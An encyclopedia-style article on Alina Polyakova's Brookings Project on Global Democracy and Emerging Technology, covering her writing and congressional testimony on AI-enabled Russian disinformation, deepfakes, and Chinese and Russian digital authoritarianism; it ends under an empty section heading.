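# Alina Polyakova and the Brookings Project on Global Democracy and Emerging Technology

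## How the project was founded and what it set out to do

The Project on Global Democracy and Emerging Technology was a small research project at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, DC. It studied how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies might help hostile states and groups weaken democracies. Its founding director was Alina Polyakova, a sociologist who specialises in Russia's political warfare against other countries, which includes hacking, propaganda and other hostile measures short of military force. She held the title by June 2019 and, according to her Vail Symposium speaker biography, stayed at Brookings until February 2020, so the project's documented time under her is about eight months. She then ran the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

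Polyakova worked on European politics before she turned to technology. In the Brookings interview *Meet Alina Polyakova, David Rubenstein Fellow*, she described growing up in Kyiv, moving with her family to Atlanta in 1991, and studying Europe's far-right parties for her doctorate at Berkeley, which included about two years of interviews in Ukraine. She then became director of research for Europe and Eurasia at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. CNAS's *Dr. Alina Polyakova* says she developed and led its work on disinformation and Russia. Brookings' *2017 Rubenstein Fellows* lists her in the first class of a new fellowship. The ten fellows had two-year terms, which Brookings paid for with a gift from its trustee David Rubenstein, a founder of the Carlyle Group. In the interview, she said she had never expected to work on emerging technology. She joked that she always looks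 at the dark side of things, and said she was interested in the technology's malicious use.

Disinformation is misleading information spread intentionally to influence a society. An influence operation is an organised, often covert, effort by a state or group to shape opinion or politics in another country. Its tools include disinformation, leaking stolen emails and financing friendly parties. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. *Exporting digital authoritarianism* (Polyakova and Meserole, 2019) defines digital authoritarianism as authoritarian regimes' use of digital information technology to surveil, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad.

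### Three papers from 2018

Three papers that Polyakova wrote or co-wrote in 2018 already contain most of the thinking behind the project. They predate the first dated mention of the project's name, so they count as its background rather than its output.

In March, Polyakova and Boyer (2018) argued in *The Future of Political Warfare* that the methods Russia had used against the 2016 US election were already out of date. (Spencer Boyer had recently been the US government's national intelligence officer for Europe.) They began by explaining that analysts could catch fake accounts at the time by learning an operation's patterns. Bots, the accounts that software runs, were fairly easy to spot because many became active at the same moment, posted repetitive text on a schedule, and posted faster than a human could. People still had to produce the divisive material that the bots amplified.

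Polyakova and Boyer expected AI to remove them. Software would adapt to new settings, suggest relevant posts of its own, hold sensible conversations within limits, and predict how a reader would feel about what it wrote. It would use personal data to choose whom to approach. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell such data, already held as many as 3,000 pieces of information on a single American consumer, and the reaction buttons that Facebook added in 2016 showed which posts made a person sad or angry. The paper's example is a campaign that finds young, unemployed white men in Germany who are likely to vote for the far right and sends them stories about Syrian refugees exploiting the welfare system.

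Deepfakes made the threat of disinformation worse. Russian disinformation relied on volume and repetition, and in 2018 fact-checkers could still expose a doctored photograph or a false quotation once they found it. Polyakova and Boyer imagined a fake video of a political leader insulting the country's citizens. Thousands of accounts would spread it, and targeted advertising would show it to the people most likely to take offence. By the time officials debunked it, the next video would be spreading.

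They expected all this within three to five years, and possibly sooner. Russia's first known use of AI in its war against Ukraine came within that period, in 2022. It was a deepfake video in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell his troops to lay down their weapons. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, the video was of very low quality and had little real impact. The forecast was accurate about the method but, at least in that case, much less accurate about its effect.

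In May, Polyakova and Chris Meserole, a Brookings colleague who worked on AI and security, published *Disinformation Wars* in *Foreign Policy*. Brookings republished it as *The West is ill-prepared for the wave of “deep fakes”*. *Disinformation Wars* gave a technical reason to expect detection to fail. Many deepfakes of the time came from generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, a second tries to tell them from real samples, and the first improves by learning to get past the second. Because the system that produces the fakes already includes a detector, a better detector can be used to train a better forger.

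This is a good argument against relying on any one detector for long. It doesn't show that detection is hopeless, because defenders can retrain too. Meserole and Polyakova claimed only that other algorithms cannot *easily* catch deepfakes. They concluded that governments and companies would also need "new models of social verification", which the article doesn't define.

Their other worries were less about AI. Google, Facebook and Twitter remained open to manipulation, and Facebook's warning label for disputed stories had made users more likely to engage with them. Decentralised applications run on networks that no single company controls, so there might be nobody to ask to remove content. One file-sharing protocol, IPFS, had no method for deleting anything. They conceded that these applications were still niche, but saw that as a reason to act early. They also wanted more attention paid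 to the advertising markets, data brokers and search-ranking services that carry false stories to readers, while most researchers were tracking the stories themselves.

The article's complaint that technology research and the work against disinformation were running on "parallel, disconnected tracks" bears directly on the later project. The European Commission had just called for at least 20 billion euros of spending on AI research by 2020, with nothing earmarked for disinformation, while Europe's programmes against disinformation concentrated on education and fact-checking and left AI out.

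Neither paper explained why Russia in particular would benefit from advances in AI. Polyakova addressed that question in *Weapons of the weak*, which she wrote alone and Brookings published in November. She acknowledged that Russia was behind in the field. By the estimates she cited, it spent about $12.5 million a year on AI research, while the US Department of Defense alone spent $7.4 billion on AI and related fields and China planned to invest $150 billion through 2030. No Russian city ranked among the world's top twenty centres for AI. Skilled workers were leaving, sanctions were hurting the country, and the state had just failed to block the messaging app Telegram, disrupting banking apps and online games in the attempt.

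Polyakova argued that a state can use a tool without having invented it. The Russian operation of 2016 contained little new technology. It relied on the advertising tools that Facebook and others sell to any company, and the Kremlin realized before others did that these tools would work just as well for disinformation. If AI tools also became cheap commercial products, Russia could adopt them in the same way and let others pay for the research.

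Polyakova put the known cost of the 2016 operation at around four million dollars. The largest item is about $3 million over two years for the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" whose staff posed as Americans online. She based that figure on the agency's monthly budget of about $1.25 million and the roughly one-tenth of its employees who worked in English. Facebook advertisements cost $100,000, a scouting trip by two agents $50,000 and Google advertisements $4,700, bringing the total to a little under $3.2 million. The rest is not itemised, and presumably covers producing content and hacking the Democratic Party. The estimate is rough, but even at ten times the amount, the operation would be cheap by the standards of military spending.

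The paper's evidence for "high returns" is weaker. It cites the 125 million Americans whom the agency's content reached on Facebook, but reach measures only how many people may have had a post in front of them. A claim that disinformation is high-impact needs evidence that it changed minds or votes. Polyakova and Boyer had made an even looser comparison in March, when they set a reach of 150 million on Facebook and Instagram against a cost of only $100,000, which covered advertising but not the wages of the people who wrote the posts.

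In the November paper, Polyakova then named the advances that a state like Russia could borrow. Synthetic video and audio would replace static memes and false news stories, and would reach people who cannot read; in India, false videos on WhatsApp had already incited riots and murders. A state might use software that recognises and imitates emotion to befriend an intelligence officer or a politician and draw out secrets without hacking an email account. Better advertising technology would target all of this precisely. To illustrate, she used a scenario from the researchers Dipayan Ghosh and Ben Scott, in which an operator tracks opinion across every congressional district and then launches a local campaign to discourage voting where it would matter most.

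Polyakova's argument depends on the premise that a fake costs far less to make than to debunk or trace. Anyone can buy a commercial tool, including Russia's opponents, so access alone gives nobody an edge. She gave no figures to support the premise, and it may be wrong. Her wider thesis has lasted, though. She repeated it to Congress in June 2019, in testimony that called digital information warfare "the perfect weapon" for a weak power. Much later, OODA Loop's *Russia’s AI Gambit*, summarising a study by the analyst Samuel Bendett, described a Russia that lags behind the United States and China and compensates by using AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

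The March and November papers both recommended that Western governments deter such attacks by announcing the consequences in advance. Both acknowledged that this is difficult because deterrence requires knowing who attacked, and a well-run influence operation hides that. In November Polyakova put a more modest task ahead of any threats, which was to close the knowledge gap between policymakers and the technology industry. She added that research where technology meets geopolitics was "sorely lacking", a shortage that a think tank can help address.

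### The agenda

The fullest surviving statement of the project's aims is a Brookings job advertisement for a research analyst, which Joly MacFie forwarded to the Association of Internet Researchers mailing list in *HELP WANTED*. It gives the core objective as preparing for and anticipating technology-driven threats from states and others, "including but not limited to Russia". This breadth follows from the 2018 papers, because if the danger lies in cheap tools that anyone can buy, it is not limited to one government.

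The notice lists several aims related to that objective: to inform the policy debate about emerging technology, close information gaps between people in technology and policy, build a common understanding of AI-driven tools and their dangers, and develop an "early warning monitoring channel".

The last of these is easy to confuse with the early warning system that Polyakova and Boyer had proposed. They wanted a government system in which technology companies that detected disinformation on their platforms would alert a designated contact inside the intelligence agencies, voluntarily if possible and by law if necessary. The channel in the job notice was to "translate the implications of emerging tech for policy". It would have warned officials about what a new technique made possible, perhaps months or years before its use, and nothing in the notice suggests that it would have been used to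 detect live operations. This was a much smaller ambition than the government system, and a realistic one for a few people in a think tank.

The analyst would support three areas of work. The first was monitoring developments in AI and related technologies, which included setting up a process for doing so and writing about the developments for people in foreign and public policy. The second was a series of quarterly policy papers, which the analyst would help research and publish. At that rate, the project would have published two or three papers between June 2019 and Polyakova's departure. The third was regular meetings of senior people from government and the technology sector.

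These were plans described in a job notice, which is not evidence that the channel ever opened or that the papers appeared.

### Dates, money and people

The notice describes the project as new and places it in the Center on the United States and Europe, part of Brookings' Foreign Policy program. The heading of Polyakova's July 2019 testimony to a House subcommittee, *United States Efforts to Counter Russian Disinformation and Malign Influence* (2019), supports this placement by listing her directorship, then the center, then the program. DISARM's directory entry, *Brookings Institution*, instead lists the project under Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, but a third party's directory carries less weight than Brookings' own advertisement and the director's testimony.

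The project's start date is harder to establish. Polyakova joined Brookings in 2017, but that is when her fellowship began, not necessarily the project. On 26 March 2019, an NPR host introduced her simply as a foreign policy fellow, according to a transcript published by the Virginia station WVTF, *Did Mueller's Indictments Curb Russian Activity In U.S. Elections?* (2019). This is weak evidence that she was not yet directing the project, since radio hosts often shorten titles. The earliest dated reference to her as the project's director is from 13 June, when the Atlantic Council released Polyakova and Fried's *Democratic defense against disinformation 2.0* (2019). Brookings also gave her that title a week later in its introduction to her House Judiciary Committee testimony, *Lessons from the Mueller report on Russian political warfare*. A launch in the first half of 2019 fits these dates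 best, though the project could have existed for some months before its name appeared in print.

Brookings seems to have left no public page, launch announcement, list of funders or list of staff for the project. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, funded the March 2018 paper, and Rubenstein's gift funded the fellowship, but it is unclear who funded the project itself. The record includes one named director and one advertised vacancy, with no sign of who filled it.

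The notice also says that the analyst would work with the "project directors", in the plural, but no available document names a second one. The documents suggest that it was not Meserole, although he had written *Disinformation Wars* with Polyakova, she and Boyer had thanked him for comments on the March paper, and he was her co-author again on the August 2019 report about China and Russia. The author notes to that report describe Polyakova as the project's founding director and Meserole as a fellow in Foreign Policy. His curriculum vitae of January 2020, which Brookings hosted, lists him from 2019 as deputy director of the Brookings A.I. & Emerging Tech Initiative, a separate undertaking with a similar name, and gives him no position in Polyakova's project.

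## Work on disinformation and democratic decline, June to November 2019

Polyakova testified to Congress three times in the four weeks after the project's name first appeared in print. She spoke to a Senate subcommittee about Ukraine on 18 June and to the House Judiciary Committee about the Mueller report on 20 June. On 10 July she told the House Appropriations subcommittee that oversees the State Department's budget how Russia's disinformation operations worked and what she wanted Congress to do about them.

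Much of that testimony came from *Democratic Defense Against Disinformation 2.0*, which she had written with Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland. The Atlantic Council published it in June. In November, Brookings published *The Democracy Playbook* (2019), a handbook on resisting democratic decline that Polyakova wrote with Eisen, Kenealy and two others. She used her title as the project's director in all three works, but none credits the project itself.

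### How the Russian operation worked

Polyakova opened her July testimony with Operation Infektion, a KGB campaign in the 1980s that spread the story that the CIA had invented the AIDS virus as a weapon. The KGB planted the story in a small Soviet-controlled newspaper in India, Soviet outlets repeated it around the world, and it eventually reached the Western press. The whole cycle took about five years. Polyakova told the subcommittee that what used to take years now took minutes. The comparison is uneven because the five years include the story's decline, while the minutes cover only how fast a post can spread.

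She then described the growth of the Internet Research Agency. Its staff rose from about 225–250 people in early 2015 to 800–900 by mid-year, and it began making videos and graphics. By 2016, 80–90 of its employees worked on the United States. The monthly budget of $1.25 million, which she had used for her 2018 cost estimate, covered all the agency's operations.

The agency's employees built audiences with nonpolitical posts and bought advertisements to attract more readers. They spent about $100,000 on more than 3,500 advertisements, an average of less than $30 each. Polyakova concluded from the small sum that advertising was a minor part of the operation. This was a sounder use of the figure than in the March 2018 paper, which compared it with the operation's entire reach.

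Facebook estimated that the agency's accounts reached as many as 126 million people. Like the similar figure in Polyakova's November 2018 paper, this estimate measures only exposure. It counts a person who scrolled past one post the same as a person who read hundreds, and it includes people who already agreed with what they saw. Measuring the posts' effect would require comparing the opinions or votes of people who saw them with those of similar people who did not. Polyakova cited no such comparison, and she did not tell the subcommittee that the posts had decided the election.

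Two of her other figures need similar care. She added 1.4 million people "reached" through Twitter, but the headline of the news story she cited referred to users who had *engaged* with the propaganda, a stricter measure. She also said the agency's most popular Facebook group, "United Muslims of America", had more than 300,000 followers, but that number is from mid-2017, months after the vote.

### A report card on governments and platforms

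The Atlantic Council advertised Polyakova and Fried's paper as a "report card", but it gives written verdicts instead of grades on what governments and companies had done since the first edition in February 2018. Overall, Polyakova and Fried judged that democracies had stopped "admiring the problem" and entered a period of trial and error. The table summarises the main verdicts. RT and Sputnik, which appear in it, are Russian state-funded news outlets.

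| Judged | Credit from Polyakova and Fried | Criticism from Polyakova and Fried |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | "Impressive" progress in framing solutions, including a code of practice that Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla accepted | The code was voluntary and vague, and a planned rapid alert system existed mostly on paper in April 2019 |
| United States | Indictments, sanctions, and military cyber operations against Russian trolls | It had fallen behind Europe, and no senior official was in charge |
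| Facebook | Removed networks of fake accounts in a dozen or so countries | Would not share data with most researchers |
| Twitter | Shared data regularly and barred RT and Sputnik from advertising | Its main problem was now impersonators and real people, more than the automated accounts it was catching |
| Google and YouTube | Committed $300 million to support journalism and combat false information | Less open than the others, and had not kept a 2017 promise to lower RT and Sputnik in search results |

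These are mostly judgements about effort. Twitter, for example, challenged 232.4 million suspicious accounts in the first half of 2018, but a large number could reflect better detection or more abuse. Much of the evidence also came from the companies. Polyakova and Fried noted that researchers who studied the Internet Research Agency for the Senate Intelligence Committee, in two commissioned studies, found the companies' data incomplete and in some cases unusable.

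Polyakova and Fried directed their harshest criticism at all the platforms. The platforms earn money from advertising, sensational material sells best, and precise targeting requires ever more personal data. They argued that the companies were therefore doing research that Russian intelligence could use, because the tools that find likely customers for a shoe company also find people likely to believe a false story. They thought the companies preferred filtering content to changing their business model because the change would cut profits.

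Polyakova and Fried acknowledged that most disinformation comes from domestic sources, but limited their recommendations to the foreign kind. There is a legal reason for this limit, since the United States already bars foreigners from taking part in its elections, and foreigners abroad generally lack the First Amendment's full protection of free speech. But foreign and domestic disinformation were becoming harder to separate. Polyakova and Fried warned that foreign operators were moving from simple bots to impersonating citizens, manipulating domestic groups and amplifying posts by real people.

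### What Polyakova asked Congress to do

In July, Polyakova drew four lessons from Western efforts against disinformation since 2016. No single measure would be enough, so platforms, independent media and civil society needed to work alongside governments. Exposing particular accounts or stories was necessary, but operators would adapt. Democracies should respond with transparency and accountability rather than copy their opponents. Since any democracy could be a target, allies should share information and methods in a "Counter Disinformation Coalition".

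Polyakova also expected other states to copy Russia, and some already had. When Khvostunova interviewed her for the Institute of Modern Russia, whose board Polyakova had recently joined, Facebook had just removed several campaigns backed by the Russian and Iranian governments.

Her main proposal for the government was a "fusion cell", an office that would coordinate the work of different agencies. One model was the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States established after the attacks of September 2001. In the June paper, she and Fried had proposed that such an office decide in advance when the government should respond to a campaign, when it should stay silent, and who should deliver any response. They pointed out that a public rebuttal can carry a false story to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

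She also wanted a rapid alert system through which the government would warn the public, allies and social media companies about campaigns that threatened national security. In the system she and Boyer had proposed in 2018, the companies would instead warn the government. A similar European Union system was supposed to start working by March 2019, before the European elections, but Polyakova told the subcommittee that, according to *The New York Times*, it was still not operational in July.

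Polyakova supported the Honest Ads Act, a bill to make platforms identify political advertisements and their sponsors, and wanted Congress to strengthen it to cover online advertising generally. In a hypothetical example, she and Fried said a platform should not name "Americans for Puppies" as the sponsor of an advertisement that the Internet Research Agency had placed. They admitted that the bill might achieve little, because advertisements were a secondary tool and the Russians increasingly relied on ordinary posts under false names.

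Polyakova and Fried started with advertising because it was the easiest thing to regulate, since American law already allows extensive limits on commercial speech. Labelling bots would be harder, since news organisations use them to distribute articles and individuals use them to schedule posts. Removing impersonators would be harder still, and requiring everyone to prove their identity before using social media would raise objections about free speech, discrimination and surveillance. They remained sceptical of laws that would order platforms to remove false information.

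Polyakova also asked Congress to explore a federal law that would let companies collect personal data only for the stated purpose of their technology. This would make it harder to target people individually. It was probably her best proposal, because it addressed the business model that she and Fried considered the core of the problem, would hinder both domestic and foreign manipulators, and didn't require an official to decide whether a statement was true.

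Her most contentious idea was that Congress could require platforms to rank outlets registered as foreign agents lower in search results and news feeds, and stop them from buying advertisements. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people and organisations working for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department, and RT had already had to do so. Polyakova and Fried had made the same suggestion in June. In July, she also warned that undemocratic regimes could abuse the precedent.

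In their part of *The Democracy Playbook*, Polyakova and Torrey Taussig, a specialist on authoritarian challenges to democracies, described how the Kremlin applies labels such as "foreign agent" or "extremist" to any organisation that challenges it. If American law required search engines to rank registered foreign agents far down their results, the Russian government could cite that law to demand the same treatment for its critics.

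*US efforts to counter Russian disinformation and malign influence*, the shorter version that Brookings published, left out the proposals on advertising, data and search rankings. It focused on what this subcommittee could fund, especially broadcasting. Polyakova recalled that as a child in the Soviet Union she had relied on Radio Liberty and Voice of America for truthful news about her own country. She wanted more money for Current Time, a Russian-language news programme the two broadcasters produce together, and an annual audit to link their spending to signs of success.

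Her evidence that the American broadcasters had fallen behind was mixed. RT claimed over 8 billion views on YouTube, but the site's statistics showed 2.8 billion, about fourteen times as many as Voice of America had. On Facebook, however, Voice of America had 11.6 million followers and RT had 5.6 million.

### The Global Engagement Center

Polyakova also asked Congress to increase funding for the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office responsible for countering foreign state disinformation. The center originally focused on extremist Islamist ideology. At a March 2020 hearing (*Senate Hearing 116-275*), Senator Rob Portman recalled that he and Senator Chris Murphy had established the center through 2016 legislation to lead an international effort against disinformation. Murphy also gave the opening remarks when Polyakova and Fried presented their paper.

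By mid-2019 the center had a budget of $120 million. Polyakova and Fried reported that it was giving $9 million for research into disinformation and ways to counter it, and another $9 million to journalists, fact-checkers and online influencers. After leaving Brookings, Polyakova testified at the March hearing as head of CEPA (*The Global Engagement Center*, 2020).

She told the House in July 2019 that the latest defence authorisation law would probably secure the center's longer-term funding. That prediction was wrong, and the center has since closed. Her testimony gave little evidence that the grants worked, though the closure doesn't show that they failed. She and Fried listed the recipients but gave no measure of whether audiences had become harder to mislead. An audit like the one she wanted for American broadcasters would have been just as useful for the grants.

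Work of this kind also faces a serious free-speech objection. A foreign operator may amplify a real American's post, and a government-funded researcher may label the whole campaign disinformation. If a platform then hides the post, the government has helped suppress an opinion it could not lawfully ban. The blending of foreign and domestic material that Polyakova described makes such mistakes more likely.

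She and Fried recognised a version of this problem in their alert system. They asked how officials would distinguish disinformation from "media content the USG [US government] doesn't like", and acknowledged doubts about the administration's credibility on media freedom. They suggested an independent board, perhaps with Senate-confirmed members. A board might limit the influence of any one president, but its members would still have to make that distinction.

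Their better answer was to judge accounts by who runs them. An investigator can determine whether "Jimmy from Minneapolis" is really a Russian employee without deciding whether Jimmy's opinions are acceptable. The test is less helpful when a real American sincerely repeats a story that began in Moscow. It also doesn't justify ranking RT lower in search results, since RT's ownership is public.

### Deepfakes as "perfect weapons"

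Polyakova ended her July testimony by repeating a forecast she and Fried had made a month earlier, that deepfakes would become "perfect weapons for information warfare" as they became cheaper and more accessible.

Cheaper deepfakes are not necessarily more effective. A fake video works only if people see it, believe it, and act differently because of it before a correction reaches them. Cheap tools let an operator make more attempts, but they could also make viewers suspicious of all video. The Zelenskyy deepfake of 2022 had little impact even on a wartime audience, but it was crude, so it is poor evidence of what a convincing one would do. Measuring the effect of deepfakes on an election would require finding out whether people who saw them voted differently from similar people who did not. Counting the deepfakes would not be enough, just as counting the Internet Research Agency's posts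 does not show whether they changed votes.

Polyakova's other forecast in the same testimony is a reason to doubt this one. She expected operators to "blend in with the noise" by impersonating citizens and amplifying what real people had already written. An operator who amplifies an angry voter's authentic post doesn't have to write anything, and fact-checkers have no forgery to expose. If that method works, a fake video is a riskier choice. AI could still help with the impersonation, as Polyakova and Boyer had predicted in 2018.

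### Disinformation in *The Democracy Playbook*

*The Democracy Playbook* is mainly about how politicians, opposition parties, civil society and foreign donors can resist democratic decline in Europe. Polyakova and Taussig wrote the half on international actors, which includes three pages on disinformation. They recommended funding independent media and watchdog groups, increasing EU, NATO and G7 monitoring of foreign campaigns, improving communication between governments and social media companies, and spreading positive messages about democracy.

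Polyakova and Taussig's call for transparency about foreign political advertisements repeats, almost word for word, a recommendation from the first edition of Polyakova's paper with Fried. But she and Taussig also went beyond foreign disinformation. They wanted international donors to fund local outlets that expose disinformation campaigns by their own governments, and praised the European Commission for publicly rebuking the Hungarian government over false claims about EU migration policy. This filled a gap in the June paper. In a country whose democracy is declining, the government may be the main source of disinformation, which would make a government alert system useless or harmful.

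Norman Eisen, Andrew Kenealy and Susan Corke wrote the book's other half, including its advice to social media companies. They cited Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard's survey of 28 countries, in which every authoritarian regime ran social media campaigns aimed at its own population. Eisen and his colleagues wanted each company to put one person in charge of combating false information, with a budget and real authority. They also wanted companies to publish clear criteria for removing posts, assign appeals to employees who had no part in the original decision, and redesign their algorithms to reward outrage less.

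They also advised companies to support "narrow, targeted" regulation that would protect users' free speech. The book discloses that Facebook and Microsoft were donors to Brookings at the time and states that donations did not influence its findings. Its pages on disinformation and social media companies do not mention deepfakes, so the book did little to advance the project's particular interest in AI.

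### The working group on disinformation

Brookings also had a High-Level Working Group on Disinformation in 2019 and 2020. Meserole listed himself as its co-principal investigator in his curriculum vitae of January 2021, but Meserole (2020) had not included it among his affiliations a year earlier. The only other record of the group is a Brookings staff biography. *Jaclyn A. Kerr* describes Kerr, a researcher on technology and Russian digital strategy, as a member of Brookings' "High Level Trans-Atlantic Working Group on Disinformation", which is almost certainly the same group.

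Meserole's title implies that he had at least one co-leader. Neither document names Polyakova or her project, though she is an obvious candidate because she had written with him twice and her project planned regular meetings of senior people from government and technology. The group could just as easily have belonged to the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, where Meserole was deputy director.

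The group has no known publications. It may have been connected with a conference that Brookings held on 2 October 2020, where Meserole and the Russia specialist Fiona Hill moderated panels and a senior official from the Global Engagement Center spoke. However, *Disinformed democracy* (2020), Brookings' web page for the event, presents it as part of a series on that year's election and doesn't mention the group.

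A similarly named group, the Transatlantic High Level Working Group, adds to the confusion. It met in Bellagio, Italy, in November 2019, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Transatlantic Working Group Members*. Susan Ness directed that project, and the members listed do not include Polyakova, Meserole or Kerr.

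## The August 2019 report on Chinese and Russian digital authoritarianism

*Exporting digital authoritarianism*, a twelve-page policy brief that Polyakova and Meserole published in August 2019, is mostly about governments' use of digital tools against their own citizens and the sale of those tools to other governments. Her earlier papers and testimony had mostly covered what Russia does to other countries. The brief became the best-known publication of her time as the project's director. Brookings issued it in its Democracy & Disorder series, and it mentions the project only in the note about Polyakova.

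Polyakova and Meserole began the report with a January 2010 speech in which Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, argued that the spread of communications technology would lead to more freedom and democracy. They thought China and Russia had since used the same technology to reduce freedom. China had built expensive systems for filtering the internet and watching people. Russia mostly intercepted traffic, passed repressive laws and intimidated companies, which cost less.

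### China: filters, cameras and Xinjiang

In 1996, when only 150,000 people in China were online, a State Council order put the internet under state control. The system that blocks foreign sites, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, soon became known as the Great Firewall. The authorities also monitor the domestic platforms that people use instead, and often detain dissidents for what they post. In Xinjiang, the western region home to the mostly Muslim Uighurs, residents could use only one such platform, WeChat, because the state watched it so closely. Blocking foreign sites therefore helps surveillance by moving conversations to services that officials can read.

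The Chinese government was filling public spaces with cameras. Its SkyNet programme began in 2005, and by 2010 Beijing alone had 800,000 cameras. In 2015 the national planning agency set a goal of covering all public spaces by 2020 and linking the cameras into one network. The resulting project, Sharp Eyes, was also meant to connect smartphones and smart televisions, and it had already produced apps that let residents watch the feeds and report anything suspicious. Polyakova and Meserole called the 2020 goal far-fetched.

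A network of that size produces far more video than people can watch, so it depends on face-recognition software. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, wanted to build a system that could follow individuals across 100,000 high-resolution feeds at once. As an example of early success, the brief cites a concert in Jiangxi province in April 2018, where face recognition picked out a fugitive among 60,000 people and police arrested him within minutes. One arrest shows that the software can work, but not how many innocent people it also flags. The brief mentions thousands of other captures, but that figure is the Chinese authorities' own claim.

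Polyakova and Meserole were more careful than many writers of the time about social credit, the Chinese government's 2014 plan to rate citizens' trustworthiness. They wrote that a national system combining bank data, hospital records, movements and online activity into a single score was "still more an aspiration than a reality". In *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, the yearly internet survey of the American organisation Freedom House, Shahbaz (2018) explained that part of the confusion arose because much of the reporting had mixed up two separate systems. The state kept blacklists that already barred millions of people from planes and trains, while a company related to Alibaba ran a voluntary scheme that scored customers and rewarded high scores with perks such as waived hotel deposits.

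The brief shows how the tools work together in Xinjiang. After riots in the regional capital killed more than 150 people in 2009, the authorities shut down all internet access and text messaging in the region, a crude measure that affected everybody. After further attacks in 2013 and 2014, the police began a "Strike Hard" campaign of mass arrests. From August 2016, a new regional party secretary, Chen Quanguo, added surveillance that could track individuals.

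Each of Chen's tools covered a gap left by another. Police checkpoints had iris scanners and access to nearby cameras, and officers there frequently took Uighurs' DNA. Between checkpoints, the authorities could track vehicles through compulsory satellite navigation and phones through spyware that some Uighurs had to install. Small drones built to look like birds watched places without cameras. By the time of the brief, the state was holding up to a million people in camps, detention centres and prisons. Technology helped officials find and sort them, but detention on that scale also takes many police officers and guards, whom a foreign government would not get by buying the cameras.

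### Russia: interception, law and pressure

Russia began controlling the internet late. In 2019 Russians could still use Facebook, Google and Twitter, so the state needed surveillance that would work on an open network. It adapted SORM, the System of Operative-Search Measures, which the KGB had developed to listen to telephone calls. Russia extended the system to internet traffic in the 1990s, and a 2015 version was meant to cover all telecommunications.

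Russian law requires every internet and telephone provider to install SORM equipment on its network. As data passes through, the equipment sends one copy to its destination and another to the government. The provider cannot see whose data the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, is examining, so it has no specific request to refuse or challenge.

Copying messages as they are sent doesn't capture those sent before an officer became interested in someone, and the copies are of little use if they are encrypted. The Yarovaya amendments of 2016 tried to address both problems by requiring telecommunications companies, social media platforms and messaging services to store users' data and give the FSB access to encrypted communications. Polyakova and Meserole gave the storage period as three years. Shahbaz was more exact, writing that companies had to keep the contents of messages for up to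 six months, in addition to metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The communications ministry also planned to keep 99% of internet data on Russian territory by 2020, where the security services could reach it more easily.

Other laws worked by pressure. From 2013 several agencies could block content without a court order. In 2017 the government began blocking virtual private networks (VPNs), used to reach banned sites, and in 2018 it prohibited anonymous accounts on social media and messaging services. Polyakova and Meserole acknowledged that companies' refusal to cooperate had made the ban on anonymity hard to enforce, and that little was known about how the intelligence agencies used the data they collected. But they argued that collecting the data was itself a way to intimidate companies and civil society groups. This would also explain how the system could be cheap, because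 people who think the state may be reading their messages will censor themselves whether or not it is. Monitoring all electronic activity would be more expensive, but the brief's estimates, from about $2 billion to $150 billion a year, are too far apart to show how much it would cost.

The sovereign internet law, which Putin signed in May 2019, added the power to block. It was designed to route Russian traffic through exchange points inside the country. It also required providers to install equipment that would automatically block banned sites and monitor cross-border traffic. In a "time of crisis", the media regulator Roskomnadzor could take central control of the network and cut all or part of it off from the rest of the world. The justice ministry defined a crisis as a threat to the network's connectivity, an attack or natural disaster that endangered infrastructure, or a hack.

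Polyakova and Meserole doubted that Russia's plan for a sovereign internet would work. Russia was closely connected to the global internet and would have to create its own version of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The monitoring equipment would cost an estimated $320 million. Only 23% of Russians supported a sovereign internet. The law took effect on 1 November. In an article the next month, Polyakova (2019) pointed out that the government had already cut mobile internet in targeted areas during that summer's protests in Moscow.

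The law complicates the brief's contrast between the two countries. Polyakova and Meserole described a Russian model that relied little on filtering, but equipment that blocks banned sites at every provider is a form of filtering. Russia was trying to move towards the Chinese approach but did not yet have the means. The Carnegie Endowment's *Digital Authoritarianism With Russian Characteristics?* (2021) reached a similar judgement, finding that Moscow was not copying Beijing wholesale and that its abilities fell far short of its ambitions.

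### The failure to block Telegram

The brief gives a fuller account of the messaging app Telegram, which Polyakova had mentioned in 2018 as a sign of Russian weakness. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, refused to give the government the access to encrypted data that the law required. In April 2018 the authorities ordered the app blocked.

Roskomnadzor tried to do this by blocking the IP addresses that Telegram used. Telegram responded by sending its traffic through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where many unrelated businesses share the same pool of addresses. It also used domain fronting, which makes a connection appear to go to a large, permitted site. Each time Telegram moved, the regulator had to block more of the pool, eventually blocking at least 18 million addresses. Banks, transport services and news sites went down. Shahbaz reports that smart televisions and airline ticketing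 were also disrupted. Russians demonstrated in support of the app, which stayed available.

According to Polyakova and Meserole, Google and Amazon gave in to the regulator's demands to stop domain fronting. Pressure on the two companies achieved what blocking millions of addresses had not, which fits the brief's description of how Russia exercises control. The episode also helps explain the equipment in the 2019 law. Russian agencies had been testing deep packet inspection, which examines the traffic itself, so it might block Telegram without also blocking a bank at the same address.

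### Russia's small AI budget

Polyakova and Meserole repeated the figure from *Weapons of the weak* that Russia spent about $12.5 million a year on AI research. The figure came from an April 2018 article by Samuel Bendett and was probably out of date when they used it. In the same paragraph, they reported that Russia's sovereign wealth fund had raised $2 billion from foreign investors for AI in May 2019, 160 times the annual figure.

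They then compared Russia's $12.5 million research budget with China's plan for a $150 billion AI industry by 2030. Because the Chinese figure is the size of an industry, it is fairer to compare it with the $400 million that Russia hoped its own AI market would reach by 2021. China was far ahead by either comparison.

Russia adopted face recognition despite a small research budget. Moscow had about 170,000 cameras, and at least 105,000 of them used software from the Russian company NTechLab. The brief's usual description of Russian surveillance as "low-tech" is hard to apply to the capital.

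### What the export figures count

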